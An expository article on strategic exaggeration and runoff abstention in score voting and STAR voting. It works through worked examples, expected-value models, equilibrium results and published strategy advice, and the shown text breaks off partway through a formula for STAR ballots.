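# Strategic Exaggeration and Runoff Abstention in Score Voting and STAR Voting

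## How the ballots are counted and what an honest rating is

Score voting elects a single winner. Each voter rates every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Some writers call it range voting or evaluative voting. PlanetMath's *range voting* (2013) describes versions with scales from 0 to 9 and from 0 to 99. Some versions let a voter decline to rate a candidate, and then the highest average wins. Approval voting is score voting with only two ratings, 0 and 1, where 1 means the voter approves of the candidate.

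STAR voting, short for Score Then Automatic Runoff, uses the same kind of ballot with a scale of 0 to 5 stars, and counts it in two steps. In the scoring round the counters total each candidate's stars, and the two highest totals become finalists. In the automatic runoff the counters return to the same ballots and, as Wolk, Quinn and Ogren explain in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (2023), treat each one as a single vote for whichever finalist the voter rated higher. The finalist with more of these votes wins. A ballot that rates both finalists equally goes down as "no preference" and helps neither. Ties for a place in the runoff go to the candidate whom more voters rated above the other, and a tied runoff goes to the finalist with more stars. (Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, the Oregon group that campaigns for STAR, so that paper is partly an advocate's work.)

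STAR voting dates from October 2014, when a debate at a University of Oregon conference led to the idea, according to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Origin Story*. The coalition's founder, Mark Frohnmayer, later said in IVN's *Score Runoff Voting* (2016) that the runoff "corrects for strategic distortion", meaning exaggerated ratings. Accounts differ on who devised the method. Electowiki's *STAR voting* credits the first public proposal to Clay Shentrup, a co-founder of the Center for Election Science, but Shentrup wrote in *Instant Score-off* (2014) that "someone" had suggested it to him. Wolk and colleagues thank Frohnmayer as co-inventor.

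### One election, two winners

Take twelve voters and three candidates, A, B and C.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total stars** | **30** | **49** | **15** |

Score voting elects B by a wide margin. Approval voting would probably elect B too, since B would have 11 approvals, A 6 and C 1 if each voter approved every candidate they gave 3 stars or more. Under STAR, A and B go to the runoff, which A wins 6 to 5. Six voters rated A above B, five rated B above A, and the twelfth rated both at 0 and so has no vote in the runoff.

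The two rounds treat the gaps between scores differently. Each of A's six supporters scored A one star above B, and each of B's five supporters scored B five stars above A. In the scoring round, those gaps total 6 stars for A and 25 for B, so B leads by 19. In the runoff, a 5-to-4 ballot and a 5-to-0 ballot each count as one vote, so A wins 6 to 5. The Equal Vote Coalition's *STAR Voting* describes the runoff as depending on preference order, not on the specific scores.

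STAR as its advocates propose it gives every ballot that separates the finalists the same weight in the runoff, however low its ratings. People have proposed other designs. Electowiki describes a variant that reduces a ballot's runoff vote when the voter's highest rating is below 5. In its example, two voters give A 1 star and D 5, three give A 5, and six give B 4. B leads A on stars, 24 to 17, and wins the ordinary runoff 6 to 5. If a top rating of 4 counts as only four-fifths of a vote, B's six ballots total 4.8 votes and A wins 5 to 4.8.

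People disagreed from the start about whether A or B should have won the twelve-voter election. In the discussion that Shentrup opened in 2014, Warren Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Range Voting and an advocate of plain score voting, gave a similar case on a 0–9 scale. In his example, 51 voters rate Bush 7, Nader 6 and Gore 2, and 49 rate Gore 7, Nader 6 and Bush 2. Nader wins under score voting with 600 points to Bush's 455 and Gore's 445, but under STAR Bush would beat Nader in the runoff, 51 votes to 49. Smith objected that the runoff replaced the right winner with the wrong one. Frohnmayer replied that a majority preferred Bush to each of the others, and that voters would struggle to accept a rule that passed over such a candidate.

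### What makes a rating honest

Stars have no natural unit, so a voter has no single truthful way to rate three candidates until someone decides what 0 and 5 stand for. Ranking doesn't have this problem, because a voter who likes the candidates to different degrees has only one truthful ranking.

Suppose a voter privately rates candidates from 0 (a disastrous officeholder) to 100 (an ideal one), and puts A at 80, B at 64 and C at 40. If each star represents 20 points on that scale, the voter gives them 4, 3 and 2 stars after rounding. If the stars instead compare only the candidates who are running, A gets 5, C gets 0, and B gets 3 because B's rating is three-fifths of the way from C's to A's. Both ballots, 4-3-2 and 5-3-0, are sincere reports of the same opinions.

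STAR's official instructions choose the second reading. According to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Is scoring subjective?*, the voter should give the favourite five stars and the last choice zero (or a blank), may use equal scores, and should score the rest "as desired". That fixes the ends of the scale and leaves the middle open. In their simulations Wolk and colleagues fill the gap with a proportional rule, in which the voter stretches the private valuations to fit the scale:

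$$r(X) = 5 \times \frac{v(X) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

Here $v(X)$ is the voter's valuation of candidate X, $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the valuations of the favourite and the least liked candidate, and $r(X)$ is the rating, which the voter rounds to a whole star. An honest rating in this sense is proportional to the voter's valuation, with the favourite at the top of the scale and the least liked candidate at the bottom.

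The definition has some odd consequences. A voter who thinks poorly of everyone, with private values of 40, 24 and 0, casts the same 5-3-0 ballot as the voter above. The honest rating of B also depends on who else is running. If a fourth candidate whom the first voter values at 0 joins the race, B's honest rating rises from 3 to 4, even though the voter's opinion of B has not changed.

This definition also matters for reading the evidence, because not all writers on the subject use it. In Smith's example, a Bush supporter's honest ballot is 7-6-2 and the exaggerated version is 9-6-0. The proportional rule stretches 7-6-2 to 9-7-0 on a 0–9 scale. Most of what Smith counted as exaggeration is therefore honest voting by the definition in Wolk and colleagues' simulations. The only remaining difference is that Smith's exaggerated ballot gives Nader one point less than the proportional rule does.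 A claim that some share of voters exaggerate means little unless the reader knows which baseline the writer used.

Approval voting has the same difficulty more starkly. Endriss's *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* uses the standard definition, under which an approval ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every approved candidate to every candidate left off. With three candidates, a voter can sincerely approve the favourite, the top two, or all three (which has the same effect as not voting), and the voter's order of preference does not determine which. Endriss quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's 1984 remark that having several sincere strategies "almost begs voters to behave strategically".

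Sincerity can be defined in other ways for voting rules in general, but the two definitions below don't determine how many stars a voter should give B. Endriss considers defining the sincere ballot as the one with the best expected result for a voter who knows nothing about how others will vote, but notes that this would need some assumption about the likely tallies, which is hard to separate from knowledge of the other voters. In 2005, Rohit Parikh and Eric Pacuit proposed a weaker notion, the *safe* ballot, which never leaves the voter worse off than abstaining and sometimes leaves the voter better off.

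It therefore helps to separate two standards. The strict one is the honest ballot. The looser one is the order-preserving ballot, which never puts a less liked candidate above a more liked one, though it may rate them equally. A ballot that breaks even the looser standard is order-reversing. For a voter who values A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, some ballots of each kind are:

| A | B | C | Kind of ballot |
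|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | Honest |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | Order-preserving, with B inflated |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Order-preserving, with A and B tied |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Order-preserving, with B and C tied (bullet voting) |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | Order-reversing: B above the favourite (favourite betrayal) |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | Order-reversing: B below the least liked candidate (burying) |

There are 216 ways to fill in a six-level ballot for three candidates. Of these, 56 preserve this voter's order of preference and the other 160 reverse it somewhere. Of the 56, 20 show the order with no ties, and exactly one is honest. Most of the argument about STAR concerns the 55 ballots that are neither honest nor order-reversing, and people label them inconsistently. Wolk and colleagues put bullet voting among the "dishonest" strategies, next to favourite betrayal and burying, but they call giving 5 stars to every candidate on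 one's own side and 0 to the rest "honest/semi-honest". Yet 5-0-0 and 5-5-0 each hide one of this voter's real preferences by tying two candidates.

### Expected value and the ballots that matter

The usual way to judge whether a dishonest rating helps a voter who does not know how everyone else will vote is to compare the expected values of the possible ballots. A ballot's expected value is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For the voter who values A, B and C at 5, 3 and 0, a certain win for B is worth 3 and a coin toss between A and C is worth 2.5, so the voter should prefer the certain win. Expected value depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order, so a voter who ranked the candidates the same way but valued B at 2 should prefer the toss.

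Almost every possible election adds the same amount to the expected value of every ballot. If A is going to win by a thousand stars, for example, the voter gets A with any ballot. Two ballots can differ in expected value only through pivotal events, which are situations so close that one ballot changes the result.

Suppose the election is by score voting on the 0–5 scale, ten others have voted, and this voter comes last. Consider two close situations.

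| Last ballot (A-B-C) | Others' totals: A 40, B 44, C 20 | Others' totals: A 20, B 40, C 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-3-0 | B wins, worth 3 | C wins, worth 0 |
| 5-0-0 | A wins, worth 5 | C wins, worth 0 |
| 5-5-0 | B wins, worth 3 | B wins, worth 3 |

Suppose that the voter gives the first situation a chance of 2 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 10,000, and that in all other cases the three ballots lead to the same winner. Compared with the honest ballot, 5-0-0 gains 2 points in the first situation, an expected gain of 0.0004. The 5-5-0 ballot gains 3 points in the second, an expected gain of 0.0003, so bullet voting is slightly better. If the two probabilities were swapped, 5-5-0 would have three times the expected gain of 5-0-0, at 0.0006 against 0.0002.

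These are tiny numbers, and in a large electorate they would be tinier. That does not affect the choice between ballots, because making both situations a hundred times rarer shrinks both gains by the same factor. What decides it is how likely the voter thinks one close race is relative to the other, which is why polls matter so much to strategic voting. (The calculation covers only voters who care about the result. Someone who gives a minor candidate 5 stars to make a point gets the satisfaction whether or not the race is close.)

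A single ballot can change the result of a STAR election in the scoring round, if the race for a finalist's place is within a few stars, or in the runoff, if the two finalists are within a vote of each other. In the first situation above, C is so far behind that A and B reach the runoff whatever the last voter does, and the honest 5-3-0 ballot already gives A a full vote in that runoff.

### Gibbard's theorem

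The two situations in the table also show that no ballot is always best under score voting. For A to win outright in the first situation, the last voter must rate A five stars above B, which means giving B a 0. For B to win outright in the second, the voter must give B a 5.

No voting rule escapes this problem, except trivial ones. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that if a rule leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three candidates to win and has no dictator (a voter who can force any result regardless of the others), then some voter, with some set of preferences, has no ballot that is best whatever everybody else does. The theorem covers star ratings and approvals as well as rankings, because Gibbard worked with "game forms", in which each player picks from some list of actions and the combination fixes the outcome.

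The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is narrower. It shows that under any non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more candidates, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting a preference order. Endriss points out that it assumes each order has exactly one sincere ballot, so it does not immediately apply to approval voting.

A voting rule without a single best ballot can still have a weaker but valuable property, which is that the best ballot changes with the circumstances but never has to reverse the voter's order of preference. Approval voting with three candidates has this property. Endriss proves, as a special case of an earlier result by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, that a voter who votes last and knows all the other ballots always has a sincere ballot at least as good as any insincere one.

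With four candidates the guarantee weakens. In Endriss's example, the voter's second and last choices have 10 approvals each, and the first and third choices have 9. Approving the first and third choices but not the second produces a four-way tie, which no sincere ballot can do. For this to be the best ballot, the voter must prefer that tie both to a certain win for the second choice and to a three-way tie without the third choice. A voter who goes by expected value, with ties broken by a fair draw, never has both preferences. The four-way tie is better than the three-way tie only if the voter values the third choice above the average of the other three candidates. In that case, a certain win for the second choice is better than the four-way tie, because the voter values the second choice even more than the third.

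## Why score voting rewards extreme ratings

The voter who values A, B and C at 5, 3 and 0 did best by giving B either 0 or 5, depending on which close race was more likely, rather than the honest 3. More generally, when the electorate is large, a score ballot with a middle rating is never better than the best ballot that uses only the two ends of the scale. The reason is easiest to see in Roger Myerson and Robert Weber's 1993 model of strategic voting.

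### What one more star is worth

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, use the Myerson–Weber model to compare voting rules that add up points. For each pair of candidates i and j, the voter has an estimate $p_{ij}$ of the chance that those two will tie for first place. Write $b_i$ for the rating that ballot $b$ gives candidate i, and $u_i$ for the value the voter puts on a win for i. The expected gain from casting $b$, compared with abstaining, is

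$$E[b] = \sum_{\text{pairs } ij} (b_i - b_j)\cdot p_{ij}\cdot (u_i - u_j)$$

Each pair of candidates changes the gain by the gap between their ratings, times the chance that they are in a close race, times how much the voter cares which of them wins. This change is positive if the ballot rates the preferred candidate higher, negative if it rates that candidate lower, and zero if the ratings are equal.

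The model weights each pair of candidates in proportion to the gap between their ratings because a larger gap can change the result in more cases. A ballot that rates A one star above B matters only if B leads A by at most one star, while a ballot that rates A five stars above B can overturn or tie any lead of up to five. Among thousands of voters, a lead of four stars is about as likely as a lead of one, so the five-star gap changes the result about five times as often. Strictly, $p_{ij}$ is a chance per star of difference. The model ignores three-way ties, which are far rarer than two-way ties in a large electorate. It also holds the $p_{ij}$ fixed while the voter compares ballots, since one ballot in thousands cannot shift them.

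Collecting everything that multiplies each rating turns the formula into a plain sum over candidates:

$$E[b] = \sum_i b_i\, G_i, \qquad G_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)$$

$G_i$ is the value of one more star for candidate $i$. It doesn't depend on the ratings the voter gives $i$ or any other candidate, so the fifth star is worth as much as the first. If $G_i$ is positive, every extra star helps, so the voter should give 5. If it is negative, every extra star hurts, so the voter should give 0. A middle rating is as good as the better extreme only if $G_i$ is zero, in which case all ratings are equally good.

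For the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, the three coefficients are:

$$G_A = 2p_{AB} + 5p_{AC}, \qquad G_B = -2p_{AB} + 3p_{BC}, \qquad G_C = -3p_{BC} - 5p_{AC}$$

Giving A another star never hurts this voter, and giving C one never helps, so A gets 5 and C gets 0 whatever the polls show. The voter only has to decide how many stars to give B. Extra stars for B could make B beat A, which would lose the voter 2 points of value, or make B beat C, which would gain the voter 3.

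Suppose a tie between B and C is twice as likely as a tie between A and B. Only the ratio matters, so we can set $p_{AB} = 1$ and $p_{BC} = 2$. Then $G_B = -2 + 6 = +4$, and B should get 5. If the chances are reversed, so that $p_{AB} = 2$ and $p_{BC} = 1$, then $G_B = -4 + 3 = -1$, and B should get 0. The voter's honest rating of B is 3 stars in both races, but the voter inflates it in the first and deflates it in the second. The best rating for B changes from 5 to 0 when a tie between A and B becomes more than one and a half times as likely as a tie between B and C.

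The same condition can be put as a threshold. $G_i$ is positive when

$$u_i > \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}\,u_j}{\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}}$$

so the voter should give 5 stars to any candidate worth more than the average of the rivals, where each rival counts in proportion to the chance of a tie with the candidate in question. In the race where B gets 5, that average is 1.67 (one part A at 5, two parts C at 0). In the race where B gets 0, it is 3.33. B's value of 3 lies between the two.

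The calculation is for score voting only, because STAR's runoff changes what a star is worth.

### Judging candidates against the front-runners

Myerson and Weber added an assumption about which ties a voter should expect. If one candidate's expected total is lower than another's, then the lower one is vastly less likely to tie for first with any third candidate. When the expected order of finish is A, B, C, a tie between A and B is therefore far more likely than a tie between A and C, which is in turn far more likely than a tie between B and C. The voter should separate the top two by the full width of the scale and then judge everyone else against the leader alone. For the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, this gives:

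| Expected order of finish | Tie that decides B's rating | Best ballot (A-B-C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A with B | 5-0-0 |
| B, A, C | A with B | 5-0-0 |
| A, C, B | A with B | 5-0-0 |
| C, A, B | B with C | 5-5-0 |
| B, C, A | B with C | 5-5-0 |
| C, B, A | B with C | 5-5-0 |

The best ballots in this table would be the same if the voter valued B at 1 or 4 instead of 3, because one kind of tie is so much more likely than the others that it alone determines the best ballot. A voter who only slightly prefers A to B should still rate them five stars apart if they are the front-runners. So in a large election with a clear order of finish, a strategic voter's ballot doesn't show how strong their preferences are, even though the rating scale is meant to record that.

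Real polls often leave the order of the candidates in doubt, and then the average in the threshold matters again. A popular shortcut uses each candidate's chance of winning instead of the chances of ties. Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, advises giving the top rating to every candidate whose value to the voter exceeds the expected value of the winner, and the bottom rating to the others. For the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, on a scale of 0 to 10, Shentrup's sincere ratings are Dodd 10, Gravel 9, Obama 8, Richardson 6, Kucinich 5, Biden 3, Edwards 1 and Clinton 0, and the estimated chances of winning are 45 per cent for Obama, 43 per cent for Clinton and 12 per cent for Edwards. The expected value of the winner is 0.45 × 8 + 0.43 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72, so Dodd, Gravel, Obama, Richardson and Kucinich get 10 and the others get 0.

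The shortcut agrees exactly with the tie formula if two candidates' chance of tying is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. It can differ from the table above. For example, if the voter treated Obama as the certain leader, Richardson and Kucinich would have to beat Obama's 8 to earn any points, and both would get 0. Since Shentrup had Obama and Clinton almost level, averaging over the two makes more sense.

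Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, gives a fuller procedure for a voter who has seen a poll and believes that the other voters' totals will scatter around it in a bell curve:

1. Find the two candidates most likely to be nearly tied for the lead, and give the preferred one the top rating and the other the bottom.
2. Take the remaining candidates in order, from the likeliest winner to the least likely. For each one, suppose that this candidate has come within reach of the lead.
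3. Work out the expected value of the winner among the rivals in that situation. If the candidate is worth more than that, give the top rating, and otherwise the bottom.

Smith calls this the "moving weighted average" method, because both the rivals and their weights can change from one candidate to the next.

Smith also proves that approval-style ballots, which use only the two ends of the scale, are the best or negligibly worse than the best under either of two sets of conditions. The first is that each candidate's chance of winning is far greater than the next candidate's. The voter can then settle the ratings one at a time, starting with the most likely winner and ignoring the candidates still to come. The second set is close to the Myerson–Weber assumptions: two-way near-ties are rare, near-ties among three or more candidates are negligible by comparison, and a ballot's chance of breaking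 a tie is proportional to the gap between its ratings of the tied candidates. Smith considers the conditions plausible in large real elections and usually false in small ones.

Smith advises a voter who knows every other ballot to find their favorite among the candidates who can still win, give that candidate and everyone they like better the top rating, and give everyone else the bottom rating.

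### Exaggerating without reversing the order

These strategies distort the voter's ratings but mostly preserve their order. Raising a candidate's rating can change the winner only to that candidate, so a voter never has a reason to give the favourite less than the top rating or the least liked candidate more than the bottom one. Smith points out that score voting therefore never rewards favourite betrayal, however many candidates are running. With three candidates, only the middle one's rating is left to choose, and it must lie between 0 and 5, so some order-preserving ballot is always among the best.

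With four candidates, a voter's best ballot can score a less-preferred candidate above a more-preferred one. Smith attributes one example to Steven Brams. Two liberals, L1 and L2, are expected to get nearly equal totals, and so are two conservatives, C1 and C2, but nobody knows which pair will be ahead. The only ties likely enough to matter are between L1 and L2 and between C1 and C2. A liberal voter who slightly prefers L1 to L2 and C1 to C2 therefore does best by giving 5 to L1 and C1 and 0 to L2 and C2. This puts C1 five stars above L2, even though the voter prefers L2.

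Smith's other example does not use the matched pairs. The poll stands at A 100, B 80, C 70 and D 10, and the voter values A at 0, B at 20, D at 25 and C at some enormous number. The voter gives B the top rating because B's likely rival is A, and gives C the top rating too. D is so far behind that it can come into contention only if all four candidates finish near 65. In that improbable case C is also a serious contender, and its enormous value pulls the average value of D's rivals above 25, so the voter gives D the bottom rating. The voter therefore rates B at the top and D at the bottom despite preferring D to B.

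These reversals depend on the voter's uncertainty about the other voters' totals. According to the Center for Range Voting's page *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, a voter who knows those totals always has a best ballot that keeps their true order of preference, for any number of candidates. The reversals also seem to matter little. In Smith's simulations of four- and five-candidate elections, switching from the best order-preserving threshold ballot to the optimal ballot typically changed the value of the result by about one part in a thousand.

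### Why score voting and approval voting can become the same election

A score ballot that uses only 0s and 5s is equivalent to an approval ballot. Dhillon and Mertens remarked in 1999 that voters who wanted the greatest effect would fill out a rating ballot this way, except perhaps in very small groups. Núñez and Laslier turned this intuition into a theorem about voting equilibria. In a voting equilibrium, each voter casts a ballot that is best given the chances of ties, and those chances are consistent with the totals that the ballots produce.

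Their argument rests on the fact that some ballots are averages of others. The honest 5-3-0 ballot, for example, is the average of three 5-5-0 ballots and two 5-0-0 ballots. Núñez and Laslier call such a ballot *interior*. A ballot is *extremal* if it is not an average of others and does not rate every candidate the same. With three candidates and a scale of 0 to 5, there are six extremal ballots: 5-0-0, 0-5-0, 0-0-5, 5-5-0, 5-0-5 and 0-5-5.

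Their Proposition 1 is that for every equilibrium containing interior ballots there is an equivalent one with only extremal ballots, where "equivalent" means that the likely winners and the chances of ties are the same. The proof replaces interior ballots group by group:

1. Suppose that a group of voters casts 5-3-0 in equilibrium. Because the expected gain is linear, the gain from 5-3-0 is three-fifths of the gain from 5-5-0 plus two-fifths of the gain from 5-0-0.
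2. An average can equal the best available gain only if everything in it does. So if 5-3-0 was a best ballot, 5-5-0 and 5-0-0 were best ballots too.
3. Let each voter in the group cast 5-5-0 with probability three-fifths and 5-0-0 with probability two-fifths. Every candidate's expected total stays where it was, so the same chances of ties still fit, and no other voter has a reason to change.
4. Do the same for the next group, until no interior ballots remain.

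A ballot that leaves the ends of the scale unused does worse than this. A voter might cast a 4-3-2 ballot, for example, if the stars stood for absolute merit. This ballot is a weighted average that puts two-fifths of its weight on 5-5-5 and one-fifth on 0-0-0, neither of which has any effect, so only the remaining two-fifths can affect the result. With $p_{AB} = 1$, $p_{BC} = 2$ and no chance of a tie between A and C, the expected gain is 8 for 4-3-2, 22 for 5-3-0 and 30 for 5-5-0. Núñez and Laslier prove that no voter casts a ballot like 4-3-2 in equilibrium. Stretching the ratings to fit the scale, which is part of the definition of an honest rating, therefore already has considerable strategic value.

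Subtracting a ballot's lowest rating from all its ratings makes the lowest 0 and does not change the result. Under Theorem 1, if one voting rule's extremal ballots are then a constant multiple of another's, the two rules are strategically equivalent, meaning that every equilibrium under one has an equivalent equilibrium under the other. In an equilibrium where everyone casts extremal ballots, replacing each ballot with its multiple scales all the totals by the same factor, so the order of the candidates and the chances of ties stay the same. Every ballot's expected gain also scales by that factor, so the best ballots are still the best. Proposition 1 covers equilibria that contain interior ballots.

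Score voting and approval voting meet the condition. With three candidates, the extremal ballots of score voting on a 0–5 scale are all the combinations of 0s and 5s except 0-0-0 and 5-5-5. Approval voting's extremal ballots are the same combinations with 1s in place of 5s, so multiplying them by 5 gives the score voting ballots. If all voters are strategic and the electorate is large, the same candidates can therefore win under both methods, whether the score scale runs to 5 or to 99.

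Núñez and Laslier apply the theorem to other rules. Under cumulative voting, each voter has a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates. A strategic voter in a large election puts them all on one candidate, so the rule is equivalent to vote-for-one plurality voting. Extra ballot options matter only if they include a ballot that is not an average of the old ones. Approving two candidates is not an average of votes for one, so approval voting differs strategically from plurality. The ballots that score voting adds to approval voting are all averages of approval ballots.

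### What the equivalence leaves open

Under the theorem, a strategic voter can still use ratings between the ends of the scale. If $p_{AB}$ is 3 and $p_{BC}$ is 2, a star for B is worth zero to the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, so any rating for B is equally good for that voter. Equilibria with middle ratings can exist, and Proposition 1 guarantees only that each of these equilibria has a counterpart without middle ratings.

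The result also concerns elections in which all voters are strategic and share the same estimates of the chances of ties. An election in which some people rate honestly and others exaggerate is outside it, and so is the possibility that voters like to express themselves. (In the experiments that Núñez and Laslier mention, voters did not crowd to the ends of the scale, though different scales tended to elect the same candidate.)

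It also does not hold in small electorates, as Núñez and Laslier prove with an example. Seven voters rate three candidates, here called X, Y and Z, on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Voters | Value of X, Y, Z | Ballot (X-Y-Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 1, 0 | 2-0-0 |
| 2 | 0, 6, 1 | 0-2-1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 6 | 0-0-2 |
| 1 | 0, 3, 6 | 0-0-2, 0-1-2 or 0-2-2, each with probability one-third |

The interesting voters are the two who favour Y and give Z a 1. Each of them faces these prospects, with ties broken by a fair draw:

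| Ballot | Last voter gives Y 0 or 1 (probability 2/3) | Last voter gives Y 2 (probability 1/3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-2-0 | X wins, worth 0 | X and Y tie, worth 3 | 1 |
| 0-2-1 | X and Z tie, worth 0.5 | X, Y and Z tie, worth 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 0-2-2 | Z wins, worth 1 | Z wins, worth 1 | 1 |

The middle rating is the only best choice because it keeps Z tied with X. A 0 would drop Z out of the tie, and a 2 would make Z the outright winner. The linear formula fails here because the effect of a rating depends on the exact totals, and a second point for Z has a different effect from the first. Núñez and Laslier check that the equilibrium survives if every voter has a tiny chance of filling in the ballot wrongly. The 0-2-1 ballot still exaggerates, though only halfway up the scale, since an honest proportional rating for Z would be a third of a point and round down to 0. An earlier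 version, *Overstating*, adds that even with few voters a finer scale does little to change which candidates can win.

Smith gives similar examples on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest, a voter values A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0 and knows that the other voters' totals for them are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2). An honest 1-0.5-0 ballot elects A in the first case and B in the second. A bullet vote of 1-0-0 elects A in the first and C in the second, and a 1-1-0 ballot elects B in both. If the two cases are equally likely, the honest ballot has an expected value of 7.5 for the voter, and the other two have 5 each.

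In another case, the voter knows one other ballot (0, 0.798 and 0.618) and treats a third voter's ratings as random. The voter values A at 1, B at 0.832 and C at 0. From 25 million simulated elections, Smith estimated the voter's expected value as 0.8354 when rating B at 1, 0.8436 when rating B at an honest 0.83, and 0.8359 when rating B at 0. The best rating Smith found for B was about 0.58, with an expected value of 0.8512, so both honesty and full exaggeration did slightly worse, by less than two per cent.

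Lomax and Smith's *Personal Utility vs Strategy Analysis of "Range-2" three-candidate election* gives an idea of how fast the middle ratings lose their advantage. On a scale of 0 to 2, they list every pattern of other voters' totals in which one ballot could matter. Fifteen are equally likely near-ties between two candidates, and twenty-five are near-ties among three, each $T$ times as likely as a two-way near-tie. The voter values A at 20, B at more than 10 and C at 0, and chooses among the ballots 2-1-0, 2-2-0 and 2-0-0, which rate A, B and C in that order.

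Any of the three ballots can be best. If three-way near-ties are as likely as two-way ones ($T = 1$), 2-1-0 is best when B is worth between about 14.5 and 15.4. Below that range the voter should bullet vote, and above it the voter should give A and B the same rating. If three-way near-ties are a tenth as likely as two-way ones, the range is only about 11.1 to 11.4. As $T$ approaches zero, the range shrinks to the single point where B is worth exactly half as much as A. At that point all three ballots do equally well, as in the large-electorate model.

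### How much an honest ballot gives up

Score voting's defenders accept most of this but reply that honest voters lose little influence. They say an honest ballot has about 91 per cent of the effect of a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and about 80 per cent with five. Shentrup's 2008 piece gives both figures, adding "or more" to each, and attributes them to a three-candidate study and a five-candidate one. It doesn't give either study's assumptions about voters or polls.

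The pivot formula gives a rough check on Shentrup's figures if the voter's values for the candidates are drawn at random, with every value on the scale equally likely, and ratings can take fractions of a star. If all pairs of candidates are equally likely to tie, the honest ballot's average gain is 95 per cent of the best ballot's with three candidates and 86 per cent with five. If the voter instead knows which two candidates are the front-runners, and any two are equally likely to be, the shares fall to 83 and 70 per cent. Shentrup's figures lie between these, so they are believable as averages for a voter with some knowledge of the race, but a well-informed voter can lose considerably more by voting honestly.

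Averages also hide a lot of variation among races. For the voter with values 5, 3 and 0, the expected gains in five races are:

| Relative chance of a tie (AB : BC : AC) | 5-3-0 | 5-5-0 | 5-0-0 | Honest gain as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 38 | 40 | 35 | 95% |
| 2 : 1 : 0 | 17 | 15 | 20 | 85% |
| 1 : 2 : 0 | 22 | 30 | 10 | 73% |
| 0 : 1 : 0 | 9 | 15 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 : 0 : 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 40% |

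When the race is certain to be between A and B, the honest ballot puts only two stars between them and has two-fifths of the effect of a bullet vote, or one-fifth if the voter values B at 4. Critics have this situation in mind. In *range voting harmful* (2024), the computer scientist David Eppstein objects that score voting gives "a disproportionate advantage" to some ways of using the scale, based on having seen it used in polarised committees. The equivalence theorem fails in electorates as small as committees, but this only means that a middle rating is sometimes best, and exaggeration can still be very effective there.

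Shentrup concedes the point about front-runners whom the voter values almost equally and suggests a compromise in which the voter puts the two front-runners at opposite ends of the scale and rates the rest honestly. In the 2008 primary example, Dodd, Gravel and Obama would get 10, Clinton 0, and the other four their honest ratings in between. The formula supports this, because a candidate with almost no chance of a tie for first has a $G_i$ close to zero, so the voter loses almost nothing by rating that candidate honestly. The Center for Range Voting's page *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* describes a voter who rates the two likely winners 0 and 99 and five hopeless candidates at an honest 37, and argues that the satisfaction of being honest easily outweighs the loss.

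That argument is sound for the hopeless candidates, but if it relies on the loss being small, it also applies to the front-runners. A single ballot almost never changes a large election, so the expected loss from rating the front-runners honestly is tiny too, and a small pleasure in honesty could outweigh it. The two losses differ in relative size. Nearly all of a ballot's effect comes from the gap between its ratings of the front-runners, so a voter who wants to have as much effect as other voters has to exaggerate that gap but can rate everyone else honestly.

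### Sums and medians

Exaggeration can help a voter under score voting because every star changes a candidate's total, but not every star changes the median (the middle value when all the ratings are put in order). *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* (LeGrand and Cytron) illustrates the difference with five critics' ratings of the film *Videodrome* on a scale of 0 to 1: 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88. Suppose each critic wants the published figure to be as close as possible to their own rating. The critic at 0.88 can raise the average from 0.716 to 0.74 by claiming 1, but the median stays at 0.8. With an odd number of voters, nobody can bring the median closer to their own rating by misreporting it. In a laboratory experiment on dividing a budget, *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) found the predicted extreme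 votes under an averaging rule wherever the best strategy was easy to identify, but mixed results under a median rule. The guarantee for medians also covers only a single published number. An election compares several, and a voter who prefers A to B wants A's median to be higher, even if that makes B's less accurate. Majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median, is open to exaggeration too. Suppose two voters rate A at 1 and 2 and B at 1 and 5, and a third honestly rates A at 5 and B at 3. A's median is 2 and B's is 3, so B wins. If the third voter lowers B to 0, B's median falls to 1 and A wins. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) constructs elections in which a candidate leads by 10 per cent when everyone is sincere, and finds that strategic voting by 1 per cent of voters can overturn the result under score voting and by 1.4 per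 cent under majority judgment.

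## How the runoff changes the value of a star

Under score voting, a strategic voter who changes B's rating at all moves it to the top or bottom of the scale. Under STAR, the last step in either direction can remove the voter's influence over a runoff. If A has 5 stars, giving B a fifth star ties the two, so the ballot favors neither in a runoff between them. If C has 0 stars, taking away B's only star has the same effect on a runoff between B and C.

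### Two effects of one ballot

A STAR ballot acts on the result once in each round, through its stars in the first and only through its order of the finalists in the second. With $b_i$ for the rating of candidate i and $u_i$ for the voter's valuation, as before, the expected gain over abstaining is

$$E[b] = \sum_i b_i\,\sigma_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } ij} r_{ij}\cdot \mathrm{sign}(b_i - b_j)\cdot (u_i - u_j)$$

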